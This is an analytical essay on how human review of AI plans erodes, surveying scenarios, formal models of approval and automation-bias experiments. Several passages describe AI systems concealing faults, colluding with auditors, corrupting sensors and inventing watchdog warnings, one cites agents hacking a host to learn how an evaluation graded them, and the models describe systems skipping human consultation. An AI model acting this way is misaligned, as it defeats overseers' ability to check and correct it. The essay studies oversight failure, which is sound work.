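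Karnofsky then imagines an argument inside an AI company. One person points to a chart on which incidents become rarer as the systems become more powerful. The other replies that the chart would look the same if the systems were getting better at avoiding detection. Neither can prove their case, because researchers can't yet reliably read what goes on inside the systems. The company goes ahead, since a less careful competitor would do so anyway. In time, AI systems built largely by other AI systems write major companies' business plans and work with politicians on new laws.

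Review stops constraining the outcome during that argument. People still look for incidents, but they treat a low count as a reason to deploy the systems more widely, although they can't distinguish good behaviour from concealment. The pressure to deploy comes from competitors, so one remedy Karnofsky proposes is standards that would bind every company equally, as fuel economy rules bind carmakers. He concedes that his case for expecting concealment is far from conclusive and that this kind of training might work. If it did, the company in the story would have been lucky, because its evidence would have looked the same if the training had failed.

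### Would people keep planning and execution apart?

One reader of the scenario thought companies could avoid such failures by dividing up the work. For a paper about a new algorithm, one model would produce the algorithm, an ordinary program would test it and tabulate the results, and a language model would write the surrounding text. The language model couldn't fake the table because it wouldn't control the numbers. A trading system could similarly combine a model that predicts prices, a program that chooses trades and another that places the orders, none of which needs to know how to rob a bank.

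Another commenter replied that this would work less well as systems came closer to AGI. People were already using ChatGPT as a coding assistant, a therapist and a storyteller, and most of its abilities were unnecessary for any one of these uses.

The reader then proposed limiting what the system may do, whatever its abilities. A very general system could write a plan without carrying it out or having a goal that anyone else do so. If a user asks how to make money and the plan is to steal it, the user can reject the plan and ask for a legal one. This is close to the position Karnofsky defended in 2012.

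By 2023 Karnofsky saw some hope in separating plans from execution and checking the results independently, but he doubted that people would keep doing it. It is slower and more complicated than giving an AI a goal and access to a browser. While systems are unreliable, the extra work is worth doing because unchecked results are too poor to use. As systems improve, that reason weakens, and he expected "a constant temptation to skimp on independent checks".

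In the hospital storeroom, this could happen even to a conscientious purchasing officer. Suppose she reads 60 orders a week. If one in ten is wrong, she finds about six mistakes a week and can see why she reads them. If one in 2,000 is wrong, she finds a mistake roughly every 33 weeks, and her manager may ask why she still reads the orders, even though the worst order the assistant could place may be as harmful as before.

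The reader agreed that people would relax over familiar tasks, but expected them to give up review only where the domain stayed narrow. Passengers in a safe self-driving car might go to sleep without looking at the route and still be confident that the car would stay on the roads and wouldn't buy them a plane ticket and drive them to the airport. People would be more careful with an untested system whose plans might take any form, partly because they could be legally liable for what it did.

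The reader also expected failures to be easy to see. People notice when cars crash and websites break. A system that earns money can keep a record of its source, and a bank that loses money will call the police. Karnofsky's scenario requires people to know that many things are going wrong, fail to find a better remedy, deploy more powerful systems anyway, and meet no effective resistance from shareholders or the public. The reader thought this combination unlikely and asked for an example of a task in which everyone would reliably miss the harm for months or years.

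Karnofsky gave human examples. Programmers cut corners, and their employers discover the faults much later or never. Officials can appear loyal while plotting a coup.

The reader saw these as two different kinds of problem. If the people who rate AI-built websites all have normal-sized screens, they may reward code that displays badly on large ones, and the system will keep writing such code without representing the fault as something to hide. An AI that plots against people has to understand what they would object to and take precautions against discovery. The reader didn't expect ordinary training to produce that ability by accident, but Karnofsky expected it to develop as people gave AI systems more ambitious work, because it would be useful there.

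Later events have partly supported each of them. People did connect general-purpose systems to browsers and command lines, and records of how often users automatically approve an agent's actions are the most direct test of Karnofsky's prediction about skimping. Failures have also come to light, as the reader expected, though we can't infer from them how many others people have missed. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes how hundreds of OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how an evaluation was grading them.

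### From judging plans to judging results

In Paul Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), people are more competent than Karnofsky's and correct almost every mistake they find. Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, describes roughly five stages:

1. AI systems run factories, design robots and advise investors. Things move fast, but people still understand what is happening.
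2. The designs become too complicated to judge. Engineers can't say why one robot is better than another, so people judge by results instead: products sell, investments grow and cities survive simulated wars.
3. Some of the good results turn out to be false. A financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme, and a factory colludes with the auditors who value its output. People respond by penalising fraud that they discover later, installing more cameras and auditing the auditors.
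4. Machines take over the checking as well. They build the sensors, maintain the surveillance and shape the regulations. People can see that the regulations work, because nobody is dying, but they can't see how.
5. People train AI watchdogs to warn them of danger, but they can no longer tell real warnings from invented ones. Sceptical auditors always report a problem that they can't explain, and other auditors report none.

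Finally, the machines corrupt or destroy the sensors, and every report stays good while people lose all power.

From stage 2, people can no longer judge plans, but they can still review results effectively as long as they understand the instruments that measure them. This review fails at stage 4. In the storeroom, a person counting the boxes on the shelves is an independent check on the stock assistant, but a stock report that the assistant compiles is not, even if managers read it every morning.

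Much of the pressure comes from fear of other countries. Americans in the story could still shut everything down at first, but they believe that doing so alone would make them militarily irrelevant beside China. They also see little reason to stop, because they are healthier, own better homes and can point to no harm.

This story departs from Christiano's central forecast. He made the technical problem somewhat harder than he expected, society more competent and the outcome worse, and put the story at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile on each count. He suspected that a real society would be more chaotic, with AI systems committing widespread fraud much earlier. The story allows around three years between a world that is already somewhat strange and runaway technological change. Christiano thought it would be much less frightening if that took far longer, because people would have time to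 solve the problems.

### When the human contribution stops helping

One account of AI progress divides each field of work into three periods. In the human period, people clearly outperform machines. In the *cyborg period*, people and machines have different strengths, so a team of both outperforms either alone. In the AI period, the human contribution is negligible or makes the result worse, so a human reviewer can become useless even if nobody conceals anything. Chess has been through all three periods. The original account put programming, trading and visual art in the cyborg period, and leading a company still in the human period.

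A reviewer who remains just as careful can start to do harm as the assistant she checks improves. Suppose the storeroom's officer catches half of all wrong orders but also mistakenly refuses 3% of the good ones. If 20 orders in 1,000 are wrong, she stops 10 of them and refuses about 29 good ones, so her review is worth having if a wrong order costs more than about three times as much as a mistaken refusal. If the assistant improves until only 2 orders in 1,000 are wrong, she stops one and refuses about 30 good ones, so a wrong order must cost more than about 30 times as much as a mistaken refusal to justify her review.

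At that point, a comparison of results gives a hospital an honest reason to remove her. Whether it should do so depends on which results it compared. Only winning counts in chess, so a player who lowers the chance of winning adds nothing. A hospital that measures only its own shortages might conclude the same about its officer, although she is also the person who would have objected to leaving the hospital across town without masks.

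Different fields may pass through the periods at different times, skip the middle one or never leave the first. The order in which fields advance could matter a lot. If AI becomes good at AI research before it becomes good at helping people reach agreements, people will have to control stronger systems without better means of cooperating. The middle period may be short, but people may make the most important decisions about deployment during it, since they will have powerful help and can still change course.

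### Losing influence while every system behaves

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) applies a similar argument to whole societies. Economies, cultures and states have always needed people. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, and for over a century pay for labour has accounted for about 60%. Governments need taxpayers, and they need police and soldiers, who can refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence protects human interests at least as much as voting does, and that people underrate it because they have never seen it disappear.

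The process begins with ordinary business decisions. Companies that insist on strict human oversight fall behind those that give AI systems more authority. Firms and workers also stop investing in skills that they expect machines to replace, even before the machines can do the work, and this could weaken human review. For example, a hospital that expects to automate its purchasing may stop training purchasing officers. A few years later, it may have nobody who can judge the assistant's plan, even if managers want it reviewed.

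Kulveit and colleagues call the next stage *relative disempowerment*. People may be richer than ever, but they make a shrinking share of the decisions. Politicians still pass laws, while AI systems advise them on which ones to pass, draft the text and explain existing law. Oversight boards still meet, but they may need more AI to seriously assess an AI system's decision. This weakens review, because the same kind of system supplies both the proposal and the means of judging it. In the later stage of *absolute disempowerment*, machines outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to meet basic needs.

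Competition between companies, and between states, drives the process, and a remedy in one area can make problems in another worse. If a government taxed AI profits and shared them among its citizens, it would protect their incomes, but they would rely on a state that no longer needed their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to countries funded by oil revenue, whose governments have less need to answer to taxpayers.

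The oil comparison supports only part of the argument. Pensioners in many democracies do little paid work but still have considerable political influence, which suggests that the vote can protect people whose labour the state doesn't need. But pensioners live among workers the state relies on, so their case doesn't show what would happen if nobody's work were needed. Kulveit and colleagues propose ways to watch for the change, including tracking the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, how much money these systems spend unsupervised and the complexity of new laws.

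### Trust handoff and decision handoff

People give something up in all these accounts, but not always the same thing. Daniel Kokotajlo's *Types of Handoff to AIs* (March 2026) distinguishes two cases. In a *trust handoff*, people let AI systems reach a position from which they could do serious harm if they chose to, and rely on them not to. In a *decision handoff*, people keep at most a formal say.

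Kokotajlo, a forecaster who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, gives small and large examples of handing off trust and handing off decisions. A programmer who lets Anthropic's coding agent write most of a program has handed off trust, because the agent could insert security flaws that the programmer wouldn't notice. A programmer who gives the agent only a general goal, then accepts every suggestion that doesn't look absurd within two seconds, has handed off decisions too. In *AI 2027*, a committee formally controls an American superintelligence that negotiates a treaty with its Chinese counterpart. The committee members have stopped objecting to the AI because, whenever they did, it patiently explained why they were wrong and they came to agree.

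Kokotajlo compares such a committee to a child king who trusts his grand vizier. Nobody would overrule the king if he objected, but an outsider who wants to know whether the kingdom will invade its neighbour or reform its taxes should study the vizier.

Handing off trust and handing off decisions require different evidence. A board might hire a chief executive who never lies and always obeys, yet whose attitude to risk ruins the organisation. Similarly, people might have good reason to believe that an AI will not seize power and still not want it to make their decisions. Kokotajlo expects, though he isn't confident, that those in charge of powerful AI will hand off trust too early, while the danger is high, and decisions too late, after requiring human approval has begun to do more harm than good.

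A commenter who posts as Onni objected that the terms were slippery. Kokotajlo had suggested that the world might avoid a trust handoff by having AI systems watch one another, yet he also described mutual watching as one extreme of trust handoff. Onni pointed out that a company's employees could destroy it if they all decided to, and nobody says that the shareholders have handed off trust. People who disagree about whether a handoff is inevitable may mean different things by the word. Onni preferred to ask how much oversight there is, how well the checks work and whether one AI or several competing AIs hold power.

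Onni also doubted that anyone will ever make a decision that feels like handing off trust. A regulation that applies at the moment of handoff can work only if somebody recognises that moment. Kokotajlo accepted some of the criticism and asked for better terms. He had already said that both handoffs are matters of degree. He denied that the ideas were untestable but agreed that they should be easier to measure.

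The child king example suggests a way to measure decision handoff. A hospital could ask its officer to write down her own choice before she sees the assistant's. If the two differ in 20 cases out of 100 and the assistant's choice prevails in 19 of those, studying the assistant would be the better way to predict next week's orders. The hospital couldn't tell from these counts whether she gave in or changed her mind for good reasons, but it would detect a change that doesn't appear in the formal record of approvals.

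This test would miss an important case imagined by another commenter, in which a president makes every decision personally, but from briefings written by an AI. The commenter proposed calling this an "epistemic handoff". Even the president's first choice would already reflect the AI's account of the world. This can happen with a system that only advises, so it is probably the hardest form to notice.

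A handoff might also be reversible. *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* suggests that AI systems might return control once they have achieved some limited goals, or because they recognise that they can't make themselves trustworthy for the next stage. It concludes that people shouldn't dismantle their own decision-making institutions in the meantime. People must also be able to take the decisions back, which is harder if they have stopped learning the necessary skills, as Kulveit and colleagues expect.

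### The case that there will be time to adjust

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, presents a very different future. They separate three stages: inventing AI methods, making products, and people deciding to use those products. In an example from Narayanan's slides on *AI as Normal Technology*, language models are an invention, an AI code editor is a product, and early adopters use it to make simple apps. Because each stage can only move so fast, Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's largest effects to take decades, as electricity's did.

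The essay describes a world with far more advanced AI systems, in which people and organisations keep most of the control and spend a growing part of their working time exercising it. For example, an officer in charge of a hospital storeroom might stop writing orders and start setting spending limits, testing the AI assistant and investigating odd purchases. The hospital would have years to learn which limits work.

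In a 2026 Persuasion interview, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, host Yascha Mounk recalled that in 2017 someone in Silicon Valley pointed at a green field and predicted that robots would be building skyscrapers there within 18 months. Mounk observed that California's housing crisis was as bad as ever. He also wondered whether a technology on the scale of electricity was "normal" in any ordinary sense. Narayanan and Kapoor had already explained in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that they don't use the word to mean mundane or predictable.

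They have since qualified their optimism. In a July 2026 lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan defended the framework "unless and until" something breaks the pattern, such as AI that automates its own improvement. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) still expect people and organisations to limit the pace of change more than AI capabilities do. But they now say that adapting to advanced AI will take dramatic institutional change, and that institutions need serious reform to keep serving their purpose. This position is more demanding than the one in the 2025 essay, which claimed that people can stay in control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

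Kapoor and colleagues also report a growing gap between AI's performance on easily verified work and its performance on open-ended work. When they had frontier agents write research papers, expert reviewers rejected the papers. If the gap persists, people will be able to contribute meaningfully to broad plans for some time, because such plans are rarely easy to verify.

Slow adoption would weaken some of the scenarios more than others. Christiano says his story becomes much less frightening if it takes longer, and the company in Karnofsky's scenario would have less reason to hurry. The scenario from Kulveit and colleagues doesn't depend on fast adoption, since companies could give up oversight one department at a time over 30 years. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI's effects will arrive gradually, and conclude from this that AI is continuous with earlier technologies. In *AI is Not Normal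 Technology*, oliviahelens objects that this conclusion doesn't follow.

Narayanan and Kapoor foresee jobs in which people control AI systems. Companies have a reason to keep paying these people if they improve the results. If the AI period arrives in a field, they become a cost without improving the results, and only law, custom or fear of disaster will keep them there. Companies could test whether people still improve the results by comparing similar departments with and without human reviewers, provided they count rare disasters and harm to outsiders as well as ordinary mistakes.

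## Formal models of approval when the adviser knows more

In the scenarios, people keep the right to refuse an AI system's plans but use it less and less. Formal models can show how much of this follows from a few stated assumptions, and whether it requires anyone to be careless. The most useful model for this purpose is almost thirty years old and describes companies and their staff.

### Formal and real authority

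In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) asked why people with the right to decide often don't control the decision. They call the right to decide *formal authority* and effective control over the decision *real authority*. Their examples come from organisations, such as a board and its managers or a thesis supervisor and a student, so applying the model to AI is an analogy.

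In the model, an adviser looks for a plan and an approver decides whether to adopt it. At first neither can tell the good plans from the bad ones, so each makes some effort to find out. The approver has probability *E* of learning what every plan is worth, and the adviser has probability *e* of doing so. An informed approver picks her favourite plan, worth *B* to her, whatever the adviser recommends.

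If only the adviser is informed, it recommends its own favourite. In the simplest version, this plan is also the approver's favourite with probability *a*, and otherwise it is worth nothing to her. She approves it without knowing which is the case, because on average it beats doing nothing, and a plan she picked blindly might be far worse. If neither is informed, nothing happens. Her average payoff is therefore:

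*EB + (1 − E)eaB − cost of checking*

Aghion and Tirole require only that each extra bit of checking costs more than the last. A simple cost with this property is *kE²/2*, where a higher *k* means that plans are harder to check. Checking a little more gives the approver *B* in cases where she would otherwise have got *eaB* on average. She should stop when this gain no longer covers the extra cost, which happens at:

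*E = (1 − ea)B/k*

She therefore checks less when the adviser is better informed or its interests are closer to hers. The table compares two advisers, with *B* and *k* both equal to 1.

| | Weaker adviser | Stronger adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the adviser is informed (*e*) | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Chance that its favourite plan suits the approver (*a*) | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Cases the approver decides herself (*E*) | 60% | 9.8% |
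| Cases the adviser settles | 20% | 85.7% |
| Cases in which nothing happens | 20% | 4.5% |
| Recommendations the approver overrules | 12% | 0.5% |
| Approver's payoff | 0.58 | 0.91 |

If a hospital replaced the first adviser with the second, the share of cases that the adviser settles would rise from 20% to about 86%. The approver's formal rights would not change, since she could still overrule any recommendation. She would check less because that is her best choice, not because she is careless or biased, and she would be better off. A fall in checking is therefore not by itself evidence of failure, which supports the view that people can sensibly hand over many decisions.

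Overruled recommendations fall by a factor of about 25, but a manager who sees only the refusals can't tell how much of the drop comes from better advice (a factor of 4) and how much from less checking (a factor of about 6). Aghion and Tirole suggest counting refusals as one way to measure real authority, but they warn that an adviser may not propose plans it expects the approver to reject, so few refusals could mean that the approver has a lot of influence. A hospital could learn more by thoroughly checking a random sample of recommendations, however good the assistant's record was.

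### Misjudging the adviser

All of this assumes that the approver knows *a*. Suppose she believes that the stronger adviser's plans suit her 95% of the time, when the true figure is 50%. She checks about 10% of cases when she should check 52.5%. She expects a payoff of 0.91 but gets 0.52. If she had known the true figure, she would have got 0.61, so checking too little lowers her payoff by about 0.09. The rest of the shortfall arises because the adviser is worse than she thought.

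In general, if her estimate of *a* is too high by *d*, she loses *B²e²d²/2k* by checking too little. This loss grows with the square of the adviser's knowledge, *e*. With the weaker adviser, the same mistake would lose her only about 0.03, because that adviser has a plan to recommend less often. Judging a system's aims correctly therefore matters more when the system is more capable, even if the approver's judgement is no worse than before.

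*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop (2026)* reviews research in which people preferred and trusted language models that validated them more often than other people would. An approver can easily mistake such agreement for good advice and so set *a* too high.

The worst recommendation in this simple version has a value of zero, but a real one can do damage. Suppose 99 plans in 100 have a value of 1 each, and the remaining one has a value of −100. The average value is then slightly below zero, so an approver who can't check the plans should refuse them all. If she approves 50 anyway, she has about a 60% chance of avoiding a disaster, and she might reasonably conclude from that record that the adviser is excellent.

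Aghion and Tirole describe one defence. An approver who knows that some plans would harm her can withhold approval until the adviser proves that its recommendation isn't one of them. She doesn't have to find the best plan herself, but she needs evidence she can verify. For example, an officer could demand a supplier's signed delivery terms instead of relying on the assistant's summary.

The adviser may have little reason to make checking easier. Aghion and Tirole use a second measure of shared interests, which is the value the adviser gets from the approver's favourite plan divided by the value it gets from its own favourite. In their model, the adviser gains from helping the approver become informed only if this fraction is greater than *e*. If the fraction is 0.8, an adviser with an *e* of 0.5 gains from doing so, while one with an *e* of 0.95 does better if the approver stays uninformed.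 This result applies to an AI system only if it favours its own plans. Training on approvers' ratings could have that effect, as the dispute over tools and agents showed.

### Workload, urgency and a second approver

An adviser can gain real authority without improving. Suppose the purchasing officer supervises six assistants like the weaker adviser, and the effort checking takes depends on how much of it she does across all six. She becomes informed in only 10% of each assistant's cases, and each assistant settles 45% of its cases, up from 20%.

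With human staff, this has the benefit that people put more effort into finding good plans when their boss is unlikely to overrule them. Aghion and Tirole conclude that the best-run organisations always overload their managers to some degree. This probably doesn't carry over to AI. A language model doesn't put less effort into its next order because an officer rejected the last three, so a hospital has less reason to leave it alone than to leave a good employee alone. For this reason, *e* stays fixed in the numbers above however much the approver checks.

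Urgency also reduces checking. In another version of the model, the approver checks after she receives the recommendation, and the plan produces no value while she checks. If she needs two hours on average to understand a plan and *a* is 0.8, she should approve any plan with a useful life under 8 hours without checking it. If *a* is 0.95, the limit rises to 38 hours. A system that works on short deadlines can therefore get a sensible person to approve its plans without checking them.

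Adding a second approver can reduce the chance that any approver is informed. Suppose two approvers share the benefit of a good decision equally, and each bears the full burden of her own checking. With the weaker adviser, each becomes informed 23% of the time, and the chance that at least one does is 41%, compared with 60% for a single approver. The chance falls because each relies partly on the other and receives only half the benefit of her own work. But if the effort of checking rises very steeply beyond some point, two approvers learn more than one.

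Aghion and Tirole also consider letting the adviser act first, after which the approver can reverse the decision at a cost. Suppose an assistant has placed an order, and the officer finds an alternative that would save €200. If cancelling costs €300, she lets the order stand, knowing it is the worse choice. On the Sheridan-Verplank scale, this can happen from level 7 upward. Better information can't fully restore the officer's control at these levels, because she still has no reason to reverse a mistake when cancelling would cost more than it saves.

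### When the approver understands the plan perfectly

In Aghion and Tirole's model, the approver loses control because she lacks information. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) describes how voters can lose control even when they know exactly what they are voting on. An official, such as a school superintendent, proposes a budget, and voters accept or reject it. If they reject it, a fall-back budget takes effect. The official, called the *agenda setter*, wants the largest budget that will pass.

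The same reasoning applies to the scope of an AI system's plan. Suppose an approver's ideal scope is 10, and refusing the plan leaves her with a scope of 0. If she dislikes exceeding her ideal as much as falling short of it by the same amount, a scope of 20 is as bad for her as 0. She will accept anything up to 20, so a proposer that prefers wide plans offers 20. She approves it with full understanding and ends up no better off than if she had refused.

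The result is less extreme when refusing leaves her better off. If refusal leaves her with a scope of 6, she will reject anything above 14. Romer and Rosenthal give the example of a highway department that wants to replace an old bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more expensive the replacement that voters will approve, even though the best size for a new bridge doesn't depend on the state of the old one. If the old bridge is bad enough, the proposal that passes can be so large that every voter would prefer a cheaper one.

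"Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo" (1978) argues that making every programme justify its spending from zero may give agencies more power, because legislators can't let an important programme end. It also proposes a test in Oregon, where school districts had to ask voters to approve spending above an amount based on their 1916 budgets. If the model is right, districts with a low 1916 base should spend more than similar districts with a high one. The paper doesn't report the results of this test.

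A hospital therefore needs a workable fallback for when its officer refuses the assistant's yearly plan. She can be strict if last year's plan stays in force, but she will accept almost anything if refusing means that nobody orders syringes on Monday.

The proposer's power also depends on no one else being able to make proposals. An approver who can amend the plan can cut its scope from 20 to 10 if she knows enough to write the narrower version. Asking for several plans helps less if the same system writes them all, since it could offer scopes of 20, 25 and 30.

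Competing proposers are a better safeguard, but only if each gains from having its own plan chosen. Romer and Rosenthal contrast the agenda setter with two candidates for office, who both offer what the middle voter wants because each hopes to be elected. Two AI systems that gain from being chosen would likewise offer narrower and narrower plans until both reached 10. Systems that merely prefer wide plans would not compete this way, because if both offered 20, either could win by offering 16, but it would then get a narrower plan than if it had kept its offer at 20.

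The model doesn't show that AI systems prefer wide plans, but there are two reasons to expect something similar. Armstrong argues that good plans tend to enlarge the planner's role, and a supplier who charges for each transaction earns more when the assistant handles more of them. If neither reason applies and the assistant proposes what the officer wants, a bad alternative still gives the assistant power, but the assistant doesn't use it.

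### A game in which the system decides whether to ask

Both economic models assume that every plan reaches the approver, but an AI agent may decide for itself when to consult someone. Overman and Bayati (2025) model this choice in *The Oversight Game*. At each step, an AI system has an action ready and either takes it (which they call *play*) or asks. At the same time, a person chooses either to trust the system or to oversee it. She can replace the action or shut the system down only if the system asks and she has chosen to oversee. Overman and Bayati ruled out forced intervention to study when a system would accept oversight voluntarily.

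Their main theorem gives a condition under which more autonomy doesn't harm the person. It rests on two assumptions:

- The game has a *potential*, which is a single quantity that tracks both players' incentives. Whenever one player changes its behaviour and the other doesn't, that player's payoff changes by exactly as much as the potential. Each player's payoff is thus the potential plus a remainder that the player's own choices can't affect.
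- The person's remainder doesn't fall when the system acts in a situation where it used to ask. Overman and Bayati call this the *ask-burden assumption*. It excludes cases in which the person benefits separately from being asked.

Suppose the system switches from asking to acting in one situation, and its payoff rises by 2. Its own remainder can't have changed, so the potential must have risen by 2. The person's payoff changes by the same 2 plus any change in her remainder, which can't be negative under the second assumption, so she gains at least 2. The theorem doesn't cover cases where her remainder falls. For example, if being asked had kept her familiar with the storeroom, and losing this practice lowered her remainder by 3, she would be worse off by 1.

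Overman and Bayati offer these assumptions as specifications for designers, not as conditions that hold naturally. The simplest way to meet both is to give the system and the person the same score, with a large penalty for unsafe actions and small penalties for asking and overseeing. The theorem is then true almost by definition, since whatever is good for one is good for the other. The hard part is listing the unsafe actions for every situation. Someone could do that for a bounded plan such as this week's reorders, but it would be much harder for a standing goal such as preventing shortages.

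The theorem also takes the person's current behaviour as given, which matters a great deal. One of Overman and Bayati's experiments uses a penalty of 50 for an unsafe action and a charge of 0.1 each for asking and overseeing. If the system's next action is unsafe, the shared score for that step is as follows, leaving aside a small charge that applies to every step:

| System | Person | Result | Score |
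|---|---|---|---|
| Asks | Oversees | The person prevents the unsafe action | −0.2 |
| Asks | Trusts | The unsafe action goes ahead | −50.1 |
| Acts | Oversees | The unsafe action goes ahead | −50.1 |
| Acts | Trusts | The unsafe action goes ahead | −50 |

If the person always trusts the system, its questions achieve nothing, and both players gain 0.1 when it stops asking, as the theorem implies. But the result is one of the worst outcomes, and the players can escape it only by changing together. If the system starts asking again while the person still always trusts it, both lose that 0.1, and a person who starts overseeing can't stop a system that doesn't ask. More autonomy is harmless here only compared with asking someone who approves everything.

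Overman and Bayati prove that if any safe pair of strategies exists, one such pair needs the least oversight, and neither player can reduce that oversight alone without losing safety. The players still have to find this pair, and they did in the experiments. One experiment used a simulated grid with pools of lava that the system hadn't encountered in training. Both players began by intervening about half the time, which gave each many chances to learn that the other would respond. Violations fell from around 15% to zero, and both players ended up intervening in about 28% of steps.

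The other experiment used 144 office and household tasks, such as giving guests access to a smart lock when the user's instructions were incomplete. After training, the system asked at 99.4% of the risky points and 3.9% of the safe ones. A second language model played the person and chose to oversee at nearly the same rates. This shows that two programs can learn to coordinate when someone has already marked the risky points and set the penalties. It isn't evidence about people. Other researchers have run experiments that measure how well people catch errors.

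The guarantee weakens when the players' interests differ slightly. If each player's score can depart from the shared one by up to *κ* per step, the person can lose at most *4κ/(1 − γ)* when the system switches from asking to acting for its own benefit, where *γ* is the weight of each step relative to the one before. If *κ* is 0.1, this worst-case loss is 4 when *γ* is 0.9 and 40 when *γ* is 0.99. The second is nearly as large as the penalty for an unsafe action. Because the same difference in interests can do far more damage when later steps count for more, the guarantee may mean little for a long task even if it is reassuring for a short one.

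### What the models leave out

None of the three models includes hidden motives. Aghion and Tirole's adviser has its own interests, but the approver knows how closely they match hers. Their model therefore doesn't cover a system that gives excellent advice for a year to raise her estimate of *a*. Overman and Bayati say they are concerned with people who rely on AI too much or can't keep up with its decisions, and that other research deals with systems that deliberately evade control. In their game, a system with a hidden aim could choose never to ask the human.

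The models also assume that people's preferences don't change. Suppose a year of working with the assistant shifts the officer's ideal scope from 10 to 14. With an alternative of 0, she will now accept plans of up to 28. She may have learned something valuable about purchasing, or the assistant may have gradually changed what she wants. In either case, Aghion and Tirole's *a* would rise and her payoff would appear to improve.

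The calculation with two approvers assumed that both wanted the same thing, but a purchasing officer who fears shortages and a finance department that wants to cut costs have different aims. Aghion and Tirole discuss such cases briefly, without a full model. Disagreement may lead to more refusals and give each approver a reason to check the plan herself, or the adviser may play one approver against the other. A system with information about which department is more lenient on each subject could get a broad plan approved in pieces.

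Lost skill may matter most, because it can make it hard to reverse a sensible decision to check less. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that people's ability to oversee AI declines as they use it. Some of its evidence is about people taking shortcuts, such as experienced programmers assuming that code is correct if it passes its automatic tests, so it doesn't directly show that they have forgotten how to check. Lost skill is easy to add to the models, though. In Aghion and Tirole's, it raises *k*, the difficulty of checking. Suppose the officer discovers that only half of the stronger adviser's plans suit her. Her best choice is to go back to checking 52.5% of cases if *k* is still 1, but only 17.5% if it has risen to 3. In Romer and Rosenthal's model, lost skill makes the alternative worse. If staff could once have managed a scope of 8 without the assistant and can now manage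 only 2, the widest plan that the officer will accept grows from 12 to 18.

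## Experiments on people who approve machine recommendations

Experiments can measure how often real approvers spot a bad plan, which the formal models don't show. Researchers give people deliberately wrong recommendations and count how many people follow them. Most of these experiments concern a single decision, such as a diagnosis or a command, and very few concern a whole plan.

### Before language models

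Psychologists studied this problem for decades in work such as aviation and process control. In 2014, Onnasch and colleagues did a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. A machine might gather information, analyse it, choose an action or carry the action out. The researchers counted help at a later one of these stages, or more help at the same stage, as a higher degree of automation.

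The effects of automation were measured with Kendall's tau, a measure of how closely two rankings agree. A value of 1 would mean that people did better with every step up in automation, and −1 that they did worse with every step. The average was 0.51 for routine work, across 16 experiments, and −0.34 for work that people had to take over by hand after the machine broke down, across nine. People's awareness of what was going on also tended to fall as automation increased (−0.29).

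The contrast was sharper in six experiments in which the machine went from analysing information to choosing an action. The average was 0.68 for routine work and −0.90 after a breakdown, though not all six tested a breakdown. A system that recommends a plan has already chosen the action, even if a person carries it out. Requiring a person's approval may therefore not prevent the worse results after a breakdown if she has stopped working out her own answer.

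These figures measure how consistent the pattern was, not how large, so −0.90 doesn't mean that people did 90% worse. Most participants were students. A machine that stops working is also easier to notice than one that gives bad advice in its usual format. Jamieson and Skraaning, who discuss the meta-analysis, doubt that such data can predict how people will perform in any reasonably complex system.

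Wrong advice can mislead experts too. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms after seeing suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

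### Clinicians who get advice from a language model

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

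The physicians with faulty recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points. If that is an average over all six cases and the whole loss came from the three with faulty recommendations, physicians lost an average of about 28 points on those three. They didn't have to use the advice, though NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of them consulted ChatGPT. The course clearly didn't fully protect them from faulty advice, but everyone had taken it, so the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

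Machine advice is rarely wrong half the time. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that made its own mistakes. Forty-six dermatology physicians each answered 16 questions, first alone. After each answer, they saw the system's answer with citations to medical sources, judged whether each source supported it, and could revise their own answer. On the questions that three physicians rated, the system was wrong about one time in eight.

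The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones, so a hospital that looked only at the average would call the system a success. However, in 48 decisions the physician was right at first and the system was wrong. Physicians kept their right answer in 23 of the 25 decisions where no citation seemed to support the system, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one did.

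Those physicians had good reason to believe an answer when a citation supported it, because the system was right on 93% of those questions and on 66% of the rest. An approver who checks the evidence can still approve a mistake if evidence that is usually reliable happens to be misleading. But the numbers are small, and the researchers didn't assign the citations at random. Harder questions may have led both to convincing citations and to physicians doubting themselves.

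Harm is rarer when the system makes fewer errors. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial of a system that helps pathologists read lung tissue. The system, which is not a chatbot, was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, or about one in 44. In 12 readings, a pathologist adopted its error and became less accurate. This result is much more reassuring than those from the trials with planted errors, partly because there was so little bad advice to follow.

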